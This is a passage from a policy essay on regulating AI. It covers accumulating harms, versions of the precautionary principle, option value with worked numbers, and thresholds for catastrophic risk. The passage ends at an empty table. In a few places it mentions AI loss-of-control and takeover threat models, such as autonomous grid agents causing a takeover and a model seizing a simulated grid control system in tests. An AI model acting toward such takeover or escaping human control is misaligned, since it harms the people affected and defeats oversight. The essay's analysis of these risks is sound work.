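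Temporary help may also have lasting effects. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a labour-market model by Hu and Chen in which disadvantages reinforce themselves over time. Hu and Chen propose requiring equal selection rates in a temporary job market, where workers can build reputations that help them in the permanent one. But the survey also reports that common fairness rules can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the conditions, so a regulator couldn't assume that equal selection rates would close the gap between groups.

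### When correction stops working

The harm in the hiring case doesn't become irreparable at any single moment. A vendor can correct the software at any time, but correcting its effects gets more expensive once people have lost skills, because they then need training as well as another interview. It may become impossible to prove who was wronged once the records and the comparison group are gone. Some individuals' losses are permanent, but I expect the damage to society as a whole to become very expensive to repair rather than permanent, since people can retrain and new workers enter the market every year.

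A regulator would want to act while there was still enough evidence to show what was going wrong. It could track:

- how many applicants every employer rejects, compared with the number expected if employers decided independently;
- what share of a new model's training examples an earlier model selected;
- how long rejected applicants in each group stay out of work;
- how many people in each group have stopped looking;
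- how much time and money it takes to put right one wrongful rejection.

The first two would probably give the earliest warning, because they can rise before many people have lost skills. Longer unemployment and fewer applications would mean some of the damage had already happened, though a recession could also cause both.

The most useful measure might be a random check of rejected applicants. Suppose a model rejects 50,000 men and 50,000 women a year, and employers interview a random 1% of each group. If 75 of the 500 women are well qualified but only 25 of the 500 men are, the model is probably underrating women. The check requires 1,000 interviews a year and recreates the comparison group. The interviewers would have to be fair, though, or they could repeat the model's mistake.

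For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators monitor risks to the whole financial system. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these indicators would be dangerous, so a regulator can see one getting worse without knowing how close it is to a threshold.

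### Does everything accumulate?

Almost any harm can be said to accumulate. Spam wastes a few seconds a day for millions of people, and some people lose their jobs because of late trains. If accumulation were enough to justify precautions, a government could justify them against nearly anything.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety assessments should follow people's use of AI over time, because a series of acceptable answers can still have a bad effect. But they say that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. In their view, an assessment has to name a specific bad outcome and examine how AI use relates to it, and a change in someone's behaviour isn't enough. They also warn that causes are hard to separate. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the isolation, responding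 to it, or both.

One possible test is whether each further harm makes repair more expensive. If a company overcharges a million customers by $10 each, the total is $10 million, but the last refund costs no more than the first, and a court can deal with it. In the hiring case, the cost of repair per person rises as skills fade and evidence disappears. Costs can also rise for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of caseworkers, which a government can fix by employing more of them.

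A stricter test is whether the harm damages the institutions that would correct it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes a sum of individual harms from a collective harm, in which a social or institutional function breaks down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a very high bar for humanity as a whole, requiring that people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. People who hand a decision to an AI system but can still change its goals or switch it off have not reached that point. A regulator could set a lower bar and ask whether courts, inspectors, journalists and independent researchers can still find and correct the harm.

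The hiring case meets the first test if employers share a model for long enough, but it doesn't yet meet the second. Courts can still hear the claims against Workday, and legislators can require employers to keep better records. Predictive policing may come closer. A system trained on past arrests can send more officers to the same districts, where they make more arrests that seem to confirm the prediction. This distorts the records that a judge or researcher would use to check for bias, and the police are themselves one of the institutions supposed to enforce the law fairly.

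If a harm meets only the first test, faster repair may be a better response than a ban. In the earlier example, a regulator that received 1,100 complaints a month and could handle 1,000 needed only 10% more capacity to stop the backlog from growing. More capacity would not help much if the harm had corrupted the regulator's records or taken away its power to act.

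## What irreversibility adds to the case for acting early

The case for acting before there is proof is stronger when a harm is irreversible, and economists have tried to work out how much stronger. In their models, irreversibility matters most when a government can learn something by waiting, and under some conditions the chance to learn is a reason to act sooner.

### Two versions of the precautionary principle

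The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. San Francisco has a similar rule that also covers damage to people. The Rio version doesn't specify how much governments should do, and they can still reject a precaution that costs too much.

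About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives both texts. Under the Wingspread version, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect aren't fully established, and the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof. The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the precautions don't have to be cost-effective.

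Sunstein objects that a strong principle of this kind forbids every option, including inaction, which leaves the original danger in place. Precautions have risks of their own, so a rule against risky activities can prohibit the measures it requires. For example, cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which could also do irreversible harm.

The same problem would arise if a grid operator wanted to use AI agents to search its control software for flaws. The agents might crash the system, but without them, attackers may find the flaws first. Read strictly, the Wingspread version rules out both using the agents and keeping them out.

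Defenders of the precautionary principle can point out that it also requires officials to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. That helps only if officials have some way of comparing the alternatives, and the principle doesn't supply one. The philosopher Per Sandin answers the objection that the principle is self-defeating by restating it as a rule to do what a cautious person would do, since a cautious person would not follow a self-defeating policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sandin doesn't specify when the rule applies. Two cautious engineers could therefore easily disagree about the agents.

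The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle mostly avoids paralysis because it rules out only one bad argument for delay, that the science is not yet fully certain. But because it rules out so little, a government can comply with it while doing almost anything.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Under Sunstein's proposed Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face a possible irreversible loss, and don't know how likely or how large it is, should be willing to pay something to keep the option of preventing it. They may never use that option, just as an investor who buys land with gold under it may never mine the gold. But owning the land lets the investor start if mining gets cheaper.

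The principle comes from two economics papers published in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat when it may do irreversible damage. In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities can preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. Preserving it this year lets them log it next year, whereas logging it can't be undone. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the two papers established that for an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible investment, even if waiting has a cost.

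The argument holds for a decision maker who simply weights each outcome by its probability, so it doesn't depend on worst-case reasoning or a special fear of bad outcomes. It does require that the costs or benefits are uncertain, that people will know more later, and that at least one option can't be reversed. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, there is nothing to gain from delay if people would learn nothing by waiting. Economists call the gain from waiting to learn quasi-option value, and the OECD measures it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment.

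"Waiting" can mean opposite things in different debates. In climate policy, people who want to "wait and learn" usually want to delay emission cuts while emissions continue, and Sunstein argues against them. With AI, waiting usually means holding back a system. In both cases, the advice is to favour the option that is easier to reverse while the facts are unclear.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system would yield benefits of $10 million a year for two years. With probability *p*, the system is dangerous and causes a loss of $150 million in year two instead of the benefit. Nobody can withdraw the system once a company has deployed it.

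If the company deploys now and the system is safe, the total is 20. If the system is dangerous, the total is 10 − 150 = −140. The expected value of deploying now is therefore:

20(1 − p) − 140p = 20 − 160p

Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. A regulator who waits gives up the first year's benefit, then allows deployment only if the system is safe. That is worth 10 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise:

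10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p

A regulator who ignores the chance to learn chooses between deploying now, worth 20 − 160p, and never deploying, worth 0. She holds the system back only if *p* is above 12.5%. A regulator who counts the chance to learn compares deploying now with waiting, worth 10 − 10p, and holds the system back if *p* is above about 6.7%. Counting the chance to learn nearly halves the threshold, even though the size and probability of the disaster are unchanged.

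At a probability of 10%, deploying now has an expected value of 4, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is worth 9, and the difference of 5 is the quasi-option value. At a probability of 5%, deploying now is worth 12 and waiting only 9.5, so the delay isn't justified even though the danger is irreversible.

These results depend on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Assumption | Deploying now is worth | Holding back is worth | Hold back if *p* is above |
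|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the system, and a year of testing settles the question | 20 − 160p | 10 − 10p | 6.7% |
| The operator can withdraw it in time at a cost of 2 | 20 − 12p | 10 − 10p | never |
| Testing catches 80% of dangerous systems | 20 − 160p | 10 − 40p | 8.3% |
| Only deployment teaches anything | 20 − 160p | 0 (never deploying) | 12.5% |
| Delay causes an irreversible loss of 6 | 20 − 160p | 4 − 10p | 10.7% |

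The ability to withdraw the system matters most. If the company can recognise the danger after a year and pay 2 to withdraw the system before any harm occurs, deploying now is always the better choice, even if the system is almost certainly dangerous. This is because the company collects the first year's benefit in either case.

Most real harms are somewhere between fully reversible and fully irreversible. If undoing a dangerous deployment costs *c*, waiting beats deploying now only when:

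p × c > 10

The left side is the expected cost of undoing the deployment, and the right side is the year of benefits lost by waiting. With *c* at 150, the threshold is 6.7%, as before. If repairs would cost 60, it rises to 16.7%. A regulator who uses this rule has to estimate what repair would cost, but doesn't have to sort harms into reversible and irreversible ones.

The assumption that operators will recognise the danger in time is also strong. If they recognise it before year two in only half of cases, the threshold is about 13%, even though withdrawing the system is still cheap when they do.

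The value of waiting also depends on how good the tests are. If they catch only half of all dangerous systems, waiting is never the best choice in this example. It is better to deploy at once at low probabilities and not to deploy at all at high ones. A year's delay is worthwhile at some probabilities only if the tests catch more than about 53% of dangerous systems. If good tests took six months instead of a year, the threshold would fall from 6.7% to about 3.4%, because less would be lost by waiting.

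The few estimates of quasi-option value in real decisions differ on how much it matters. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to delay the decision for a year and learn more was worth over 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvement.

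### When better information makes people less careful

The example involves a yes-or-no choice, and *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows why the result is dependable for such choices. Once a regulator has made a decision she can't change, she can't use later information. The prospect of better information can therefore increase the value of waiting but never the value of committing.

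The result is less dependable when people choose how much of something to do. It still holds in one of Epstein's examples, where a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways paves less now if better information is coming. But he also considers a person who divides her money between spending and saving over three years, without knowing what return her savings will earn in the last year. Spending is irreversible. If she expects to learn more about the return, she has a reason to save more, so that she can use the information, but also a reason to save less, because the information will make her better off later.

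Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. In Epstein's model, if it is below 1, better information makes her save more. If it is above 1, she saves less and spends more now, which is the opposite of the usual advice about irreversible choices. At 1, the two effects cancel. A government deciding how much to keep in an emergency fund for AI accidents might face the same choice. If it expects much better warnings next year, it could reasonably set aside less today.

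Economists disagree about how often this reversal matters. Narain and colleagues argue that it is rare in practice. They show that some conditions earlier economists had treated as necessary for the usual result are sufficient but not necessary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one case where the usual result does fail, when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another. The result holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

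Publishing a model's weights is close to a yes-or-no choice, so the simple argument for waiting applies fairly directly. How widely a country should use AI is a question of degree, and answering it takes a more detailed model of the decision.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back to the old one.

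They assume that people learn simply because time passes. A year without a disaster makes it a little more likely that there won't be one, however many sectors are using the technology. A sector should switch when the extra output this year is larger than:

chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

This resembles the rule in the worked example, except that the sectors decide one by one and keep updating the probability. Sectors where the damage would be small should adopt the technology first, and the riskiest should wait until people are fairly confident that it is safe. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up later.

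In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, every sector should have adopted it after about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

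A more capable technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when people misuse it, and delay sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast. At a 4% discount rate, an endless stream of output is worth about 500 times its first year if it grows at 3.8%, but only about 71 times if it grows at 2.6%, so losing the first year takes away a smaller share of the total when growth is faster.

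The exact dates shouldn't guide policy. In the illustration, the two technologies start out equally productive, so switching early gains little. If AI were already much better than what it replaced, adoption should begin sooner. The result about growth also depends on the damage being very large. When the damage in a sector would be smaller than the output from the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although some delay can still be worthwhile.

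Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages a democracy. A tax that reflected each sector's risk would correct this, but a government would need detailed information to set it. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors choose freely and keep the technology out of high-risk ones until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman see the EU AI Act's treatment of high-risk uses, which include hiring and critical infrastructure, as a rough version of this approach.

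### Gans on learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that waiting is enough to learn about harms. Some harms become visible only when people use a system. If nobody uses it, a regulator who waits a year learns nothing more about those harms.

His model has two periods. In the first, wider use of AI makes people more likely to discover any harm. He compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the system. An optimist in his model thinks the expected benefits of adoption exceed the expected damage, and a pessimist thinks the opposite. The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period, compared with having no way to learn.

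| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | adopt faster | optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the lab | no change | optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

Suppose, using his payoffs, that AI yields 10 in each of two periods, and that a harmful system also does damage of 50 in each. With no way to learn, a government should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 20%. If the first period of use reveals the harm and the government can then withdraw the system, it should accept a chance of up to 33%, because withdrawal limits the damage to one period while a harmless system can stay in use for both.

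If the government can't withdraw the system, partial adoption becomes attractive. At a 15% chance of harm, irreversibility calls for more caution, so the government should adopt AI in about 71% of possible uses in the first period instead of all of them. At 21%, it should adopt AI in about 47% of uses instead of none, because it needs to learn about the risk.

The first worked example leaves out this kind of partial adoption. Suppose the company deployed its system at a tenth of full scale, and the regulator learned as much as it would from a full launch. The pilot would be worth 11 − 25p. Even if nobody could withdraw it, the pilot would be the best choice for any probability between 6.7% and 44%, assuming the regulator would learn nothing by waiting without one. The assumption that a small trial reveals as much as a full launch is weak. In Gans's model, using AI in a tenth of possible cases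 has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm.

Gans expects lab tests to work best for systems that behave the same way outside the lab, as many physical products do. They are less useful when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a lab test might show no immediate harm from a new social media algorithm but miss what happens once millions of people use it.

This difference separates the hiring case from the grid case better than the size of the harm does. Before a model's release, researchers can test whether it can break into a copy of a control system. If they can't recall the model afterwards, they should test it first. Testers can check hiring software for some biases beforehand, but its effects on people's careers appear only after employers have used it for a while. Employers can also stop using it. On Gans's reasoning, these two facts favour earlier use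 with close monitoring.

But the model counts only society's total gains and losses. If employers use a biased tool for a year to find out how biased it is, the harm falls on rejected applicants, while other people may get most of the benefit from what is learned. The Dutch and Australian scandals showed that a government may also take years to stop making a mistake after finding it. Hiring software is reversible in Gans's sense only if someone is looking for the harm and has the power to withdraw the tool.

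Preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. Gans finds that if governments invest in reducing the damage, for example through better cybersecurity, they gain less from rushing to discover a reversible harm. He also recommends funding alternative kinds of AI, so that people can switch if the dominant kind proves harmful. Otherwise the technology could become harder to reverse while people are still learning about it.

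### When delay is irreversible too

A regulator's precautions can also cause permanent losses. Companies can't recover the money they spend on complying, and patients may die while a useful medical system is waiting for approval.

In the worked example, an irreversible loss of 6 from delay raises the threshold from 6.7% to about 10.7%. Never deploying would presumably cause the same loss, so the threshold for a regulator who ignores learning also rises, from 12.5% to about 16.3%. The chance to learn still makes waiting more attractive, but the regulator needs stronger reasons to hold the system back.

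The economist Robert Pindyck analysed this conflict in environmental policy. Money spent complying with a rule can't be recovered, which is a reason to regulate later, after learning more, while lasting environmental damage is a reason to regulate sooner. Uncertainty strengthens both arguments, so it isn't enough to settle when to regulate. Pindyck's analysis is closely related to his work with Avinash Dixit on business investment, where a company that commits money gives up the chance to wait for better information. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines the connection between Dixit and Pindyck's idea and the one in the 1974 papers.

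Sunstein accepts that every option may cause irreversible losses, so the paralysis objection can apply to his narrower principle too. He avoids it by treating irreversibility as one factor to weigh against others. On climate change, he thinks the permanent losses from warming justify the sunk costs of cutting emissions. That judgement depends on how likely and how large he thinks the losses are, and someone with different estimates could use the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion.

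Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much would be lost by delay. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument that short delays lose little relies on adding up output over a very long future. It is less convincing to someone who is ill now and won't live to see that future. Charles Jones has modelled a choice in which AI speeds up economic growth but may cause human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman note that the answer depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether the benefit of extra consumption has an upper limit. Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer, in which case people should accept more risk because delay means losing lives as well as income.

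The threat of regulation can also stop people from inventing things. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability. Patients didn't necessarily lose an important treatment, and some of the missing inventions might have been dangerous. But inventions that were never made go unreported, and a regulator who counts only the harms she prevents will overestimate the value of precaution.

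Both kinds of irreversible loss favour delays that are short and produce information. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. On the economists' reasoning, the pause would have been worthwhile only if that work was likely to change what developers did next. A government that orders a delay should therefore decide at the start which tests developers must run and which results would allow deployment.

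## How likely a catastrophe must be before precaution is justified

Option value is a reason to hold back when a regulator will learn something by waiting and cannot undo a mistake. Some catastrophes may call for precaution even when neither is true. Suppose an AI-assisted attack could shut down a country's payment systems and cost $500 billion, but banks would recover completely within two years. Suppose also that no test could reveal in advance whether the attack would happen. If the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $100 million a year is worth buying.

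The argument from size depends only on how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The argument from irreversibility can also apply to small losses. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but if the model could do at most $1 million of damage, keeping open the option not to publish justifies only a short delay.

An ordinary calculation of expected harm already takes size into account, so a special rule for catastrophes needs some further justification.

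### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gave three grounds:

- people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses;
- politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come in the distant future;
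- regulators sometimes face uncertainty, where they can't put probabilities on the outcomes, rather than risk, where they can.

Someone who hears "1 in 10,000" and "1 in a million" may treat both as "practically never", yet for a loss of $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million at the first probability and $1 million at the second. People can also overreact to a vivid danger, as Sunstein has argued elsewhere, so the remedy for neglecting probability is to calculate the expected harm rather than give extra weight to every frightening story.

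Political delay is easiest to see in climate policy, Sunstein's main example, where the benefits come decades after the costs. Delay matters less for an AI catastrophe that might happen within five years, because a minister who refuses to buy spare transformers this year could still be in office when the grid fails.

Neglect and delay are mistakes, and a government that avoided both would only be following expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. More precaution than that could be justified only when the probability is unknown, because expected harm then can't be calculated.

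### Choosing the best worst case

One rule for deciding without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a grid operator is deciding whether to let AI agents switch power lines on and off without human approval.

| Option | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves each action | saves $2 million a year | an outage costing $10 million |
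| The agents act alone | saves $12 million a year | a takeover costing $20 billion |

Maximin favours human approval whatever the probability of a takeover, because losing $10 million is better than losing $20 billion. Even if the operator knew that the probability was 1 in a million a year, which would make the expected loss only $20,000 a year, maximin would still require the operator to give up $10 million a year to avoid the risk.

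The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in 1975. Neither people nor governments could follow maximin in practice. Someone who did would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule, but defends it for a limited set of cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he borrows three conditions for using it from John Rawls: the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the outcome that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must also be realistic.

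The grid operator could meet all four conditions. It has no good estimate of the chance of a takeover, $10 million a year is small compared with its other costs, the region could not accept a takeover, and attackers have cut off power before. A proposal to stop all frontier AI development would have trouble meeting the condition about gains, since many people care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine or incomes. Maximin therefore suits narrow precautions, such as keeping manual controls, much better than broad ones.

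Sunstein also accepts maximin in some cases of real uncertainty, when one option's worst case is far worse than the others' and avoiding that option does not mean giving up too much. He rejects maximin as a general rule partly because precautions have worst cases of their own.

Critics reply that maximin adds little under such strict conditions, because almost any sensible rule favours precaution when people care little about what they would give up. Complete ignorance of the probabilities is also rare. A regulator who can't say whether the chance of a takeover is 0.1% or 3% a year may be confident that it isn't 50%, and maximin makes no use of that knowledge.

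### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues gave a different reason for ignoring the usual averages in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper mainly about genetically modified crops. They were concerned with ruin, a loss so complete that nobody can recover from it. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he has nothing left to bet. If people keep taking a small risk of ruin, they will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

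If the chance of ruin is *p* each time and people take the risk *n* times, then:

chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each release of a more powerful AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation. The cumulative chance is about 10% after 100 releases, 63% after 1,000, and over 99% after 5,000. Each release might pass a cost-benefit test, but a policy of approving every such release would almost certainly end civilisation.

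The argument depends on the harm being both large and irreversible. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a grid takeover also makes at least one takeover nearly certain over 5,000 years, but people would rebuild the grid each time. Taleb and his colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for harm that could spread worldwide, and leave local harm to ordinary risk management. A grid takeover is local unless the failure spreads far beyond one region.

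The calculation also assumes that each release carries the same risk. If developers halved the risk with every release, starting from 1 in 1,000, the total chance of ruin would stay below 0.2% however many models they released. Nobody knows whether safety research will improve that fast, and the risk could rise instead as models become more capable.

A ban on AI could still leave some risk of ruin. If AI added a 0.1% chance of ruin per century but helped people prevent pandemics that would have added 0.2%, a government that banned AI to avoid ruin would make it more likely. Taleb's group is right that repeated risks add up, but a regulator also has to count the risks of a ban.

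### If any imaginable catastrophe counts

A rule that covers every possible catastrophe sets no limit on the precautions it can justify. Someone could claim that a new spreadsheet program has a 1 in a trillion chance of causing human extinction. Nick Bostrom has suggested that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, that would justify spending about $137 billion to stop the program.

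Nobody can tell whether a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a trillion or 1 in a quadrillion, but the expected loss is a thousand times larger in the first case. At probabilities this low, the estimate of expected loss depends almost entirely on how large a disaster someone is willing to imagine.

Sunstein's paralysis objection applies here again, because people can also imagine the precaution leading to a catastrophe. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson described how a treaty to limit emissions might conceivably cause economic turmoil that leads to nuclear war. Similarly, delaying a spreadsheet might conceivably delay research that would have stopped a pandemic.

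### Where to draw the limit

A government could ignore any catastrophe below a minimum probability, such as 1 in a million a year. But a company can get below that minimum by dividing a risk into parts. If a hundred models together have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, each might account for 1 in 10 million, and a regulator who assessed them one at a time would ignore them all. A fixed minimum also treats disasters of every size alike, even though a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year.

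Another option is to require a credible causal pathway, meaning a series of steps that specialists believe could lead from the AI system to the harm. Chin maps such pathways for six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. In the grid case, the attackers would have to get a capable model, enter the operator's network, reach the control system, disconnect the power and keep engineers out long enough to do serious damage. The advantage is that researchers can check each step and defenders can try to block one.

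A pathway can be believable and still very unlikely. If each of the five steps in the grid case had a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous step had succeeded, the attackers would complete all five only about 3% of the time. Adding detail to a story tends to make it more convincing but less probable. The test can also miss real dangers. Companies had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for over 40 years before chemists worked out in 1974 how the gases could destroy the ozone layer. A regulator who asked for a pathway in 1960 would not have found this one.

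The government could instead cap its spending on prevention, for instance at a share of the budget. A cap stops a huge imagined loss from justifying unlimited spending, and the government can set one without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But a cap doesn't show which catastrophes to spend the money on, and it rules out precautions that cost more than the cap even when the evidence for them is strong.

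In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested that governments divide the cost of a precaution by the size of the loss to find the probability at which the precaution breaks even. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would remove the risk of a takeover that causes $20 billion in losses, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of a takeover is above 0.25%. An official who can't estimate the chance may still be able to judge whether it is above or below that figure.

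Policymakers might sensibly use the pathway test to decide which catastrophes to study, and a break-even probability to decide how much to spend on each. A strict minimum probability makes sense only where people can measure risks well enough to tell whether they fall above or below it.

### Limits in other industries

Some industries have numerical limits on risk. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. They found that government agencies in these sectors commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that their products or facilities are safe enough. AI companies, they noted, had mostly governed themselves.

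In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant. HSE based it on the level of risk that society had tolerated around the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

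| Activity | Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Major industrial site, Britain | accident killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Nuclear reactor, US | damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Nuclear reactor, US | large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| Large passenger aircraft | a system failure that would cause a catastrophic crash | about 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

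The nuclear figures are the ones Behrens and Özcan give for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. France's limits are often stricter. British nuclear regulators rely less on fixed numbers and expect operators to reduce risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it was worth. HSE takes the same approach to industrial risks below its limit but not negligible, so a chemical plant with a 1 in 6,000 chance of killing 50 people would not automatically be acceptable.

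The aviation number comes from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could cause such an accident and divided this rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

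Engineers can't directly measure how often a very rare failure happens, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts that fail more often. If a valve sticks once in 1,000 years and its independent backup fails one time in 100 when needed, both will fail about once in 100,000 years. The estimate is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if the plane's automated flight control system malfunctioned. Pilots could not regain control in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

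By the mid-2020s, the world's nuclear reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered major core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the US limit. However, four of these five reactors were outside the United States, and the three at Fukushima failed together. Even an industry with decades of records and detailed engineering models can therefore have more disasters than its targets allow.

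### Applying the British limit to the grid case

HSE's limit was not written for AI, but its 50 deaths are close to the casualty threshold in recent US laws. A regulator who applied it to the grid case would need the yearly chance that attackers use AI to cause a blackout that kills at least 50 people. She could multiply three hypothetical estimates:

- a 1 in 10 chance each year that a capable group tries;
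- a 1 in 50 chance that the attempt succeeds because of AI;
- a 1 in 4 chance that the resulting blackout kills 50 or more people.

The result is 1 in 2,000 a year, two and a half times the limit. But if the chance of success is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 50, it falls to 1 in 20,000, well within the limit. Specialists could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much an AI system adds to an attack, which would be enough to change whether the risk exceeds the limit.

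The other estimates are no more certain. The chance of an attempted attack can change, because attackers may try more often once they hear that a model works. Even deaths are hard to count, and estimates of the toll from the 2025 Iberian blackout differed widely.

She would also have to choose what the limit applies to. If Britain had 1,000 industrial sites exactly at HSE's limit, the chance of at least one such accident in a given year would be about 18%. A limit of 1 in 5,000 for each AI model would allow a much larger total risk if there were hundreds of models. Attackers could also use any one of those models against many grids.

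Waiting for evidence would not settle the matter, because it would take about 15,000 years without such an attack to show from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk was below 1 in 5,000.

The limit can still help her ask developers better questions. With the other two estimates unchanged, the risk would be acceptable only if AI made an attempt succeed less than 1 time in 125. If a model took control of a realistic copy of a grid's control system in 3 of 20 tests, its developer would struggle to argue that the real figure was below 1 in 125. She could then insist on stronger safeguards without claiming to know the exact risk. The FRONTIER Act would use a balancing test rather than a fixed number.

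### What 272 experts expected

The most detailed recent estimates for AI come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey that produced the 21% and 12% figures for weapons and cyberattacks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds. The survey included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of self-identified experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

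For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific protections, and again on the assumption that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Infrastructure | Unequal treatment |
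|---|---|---|---|
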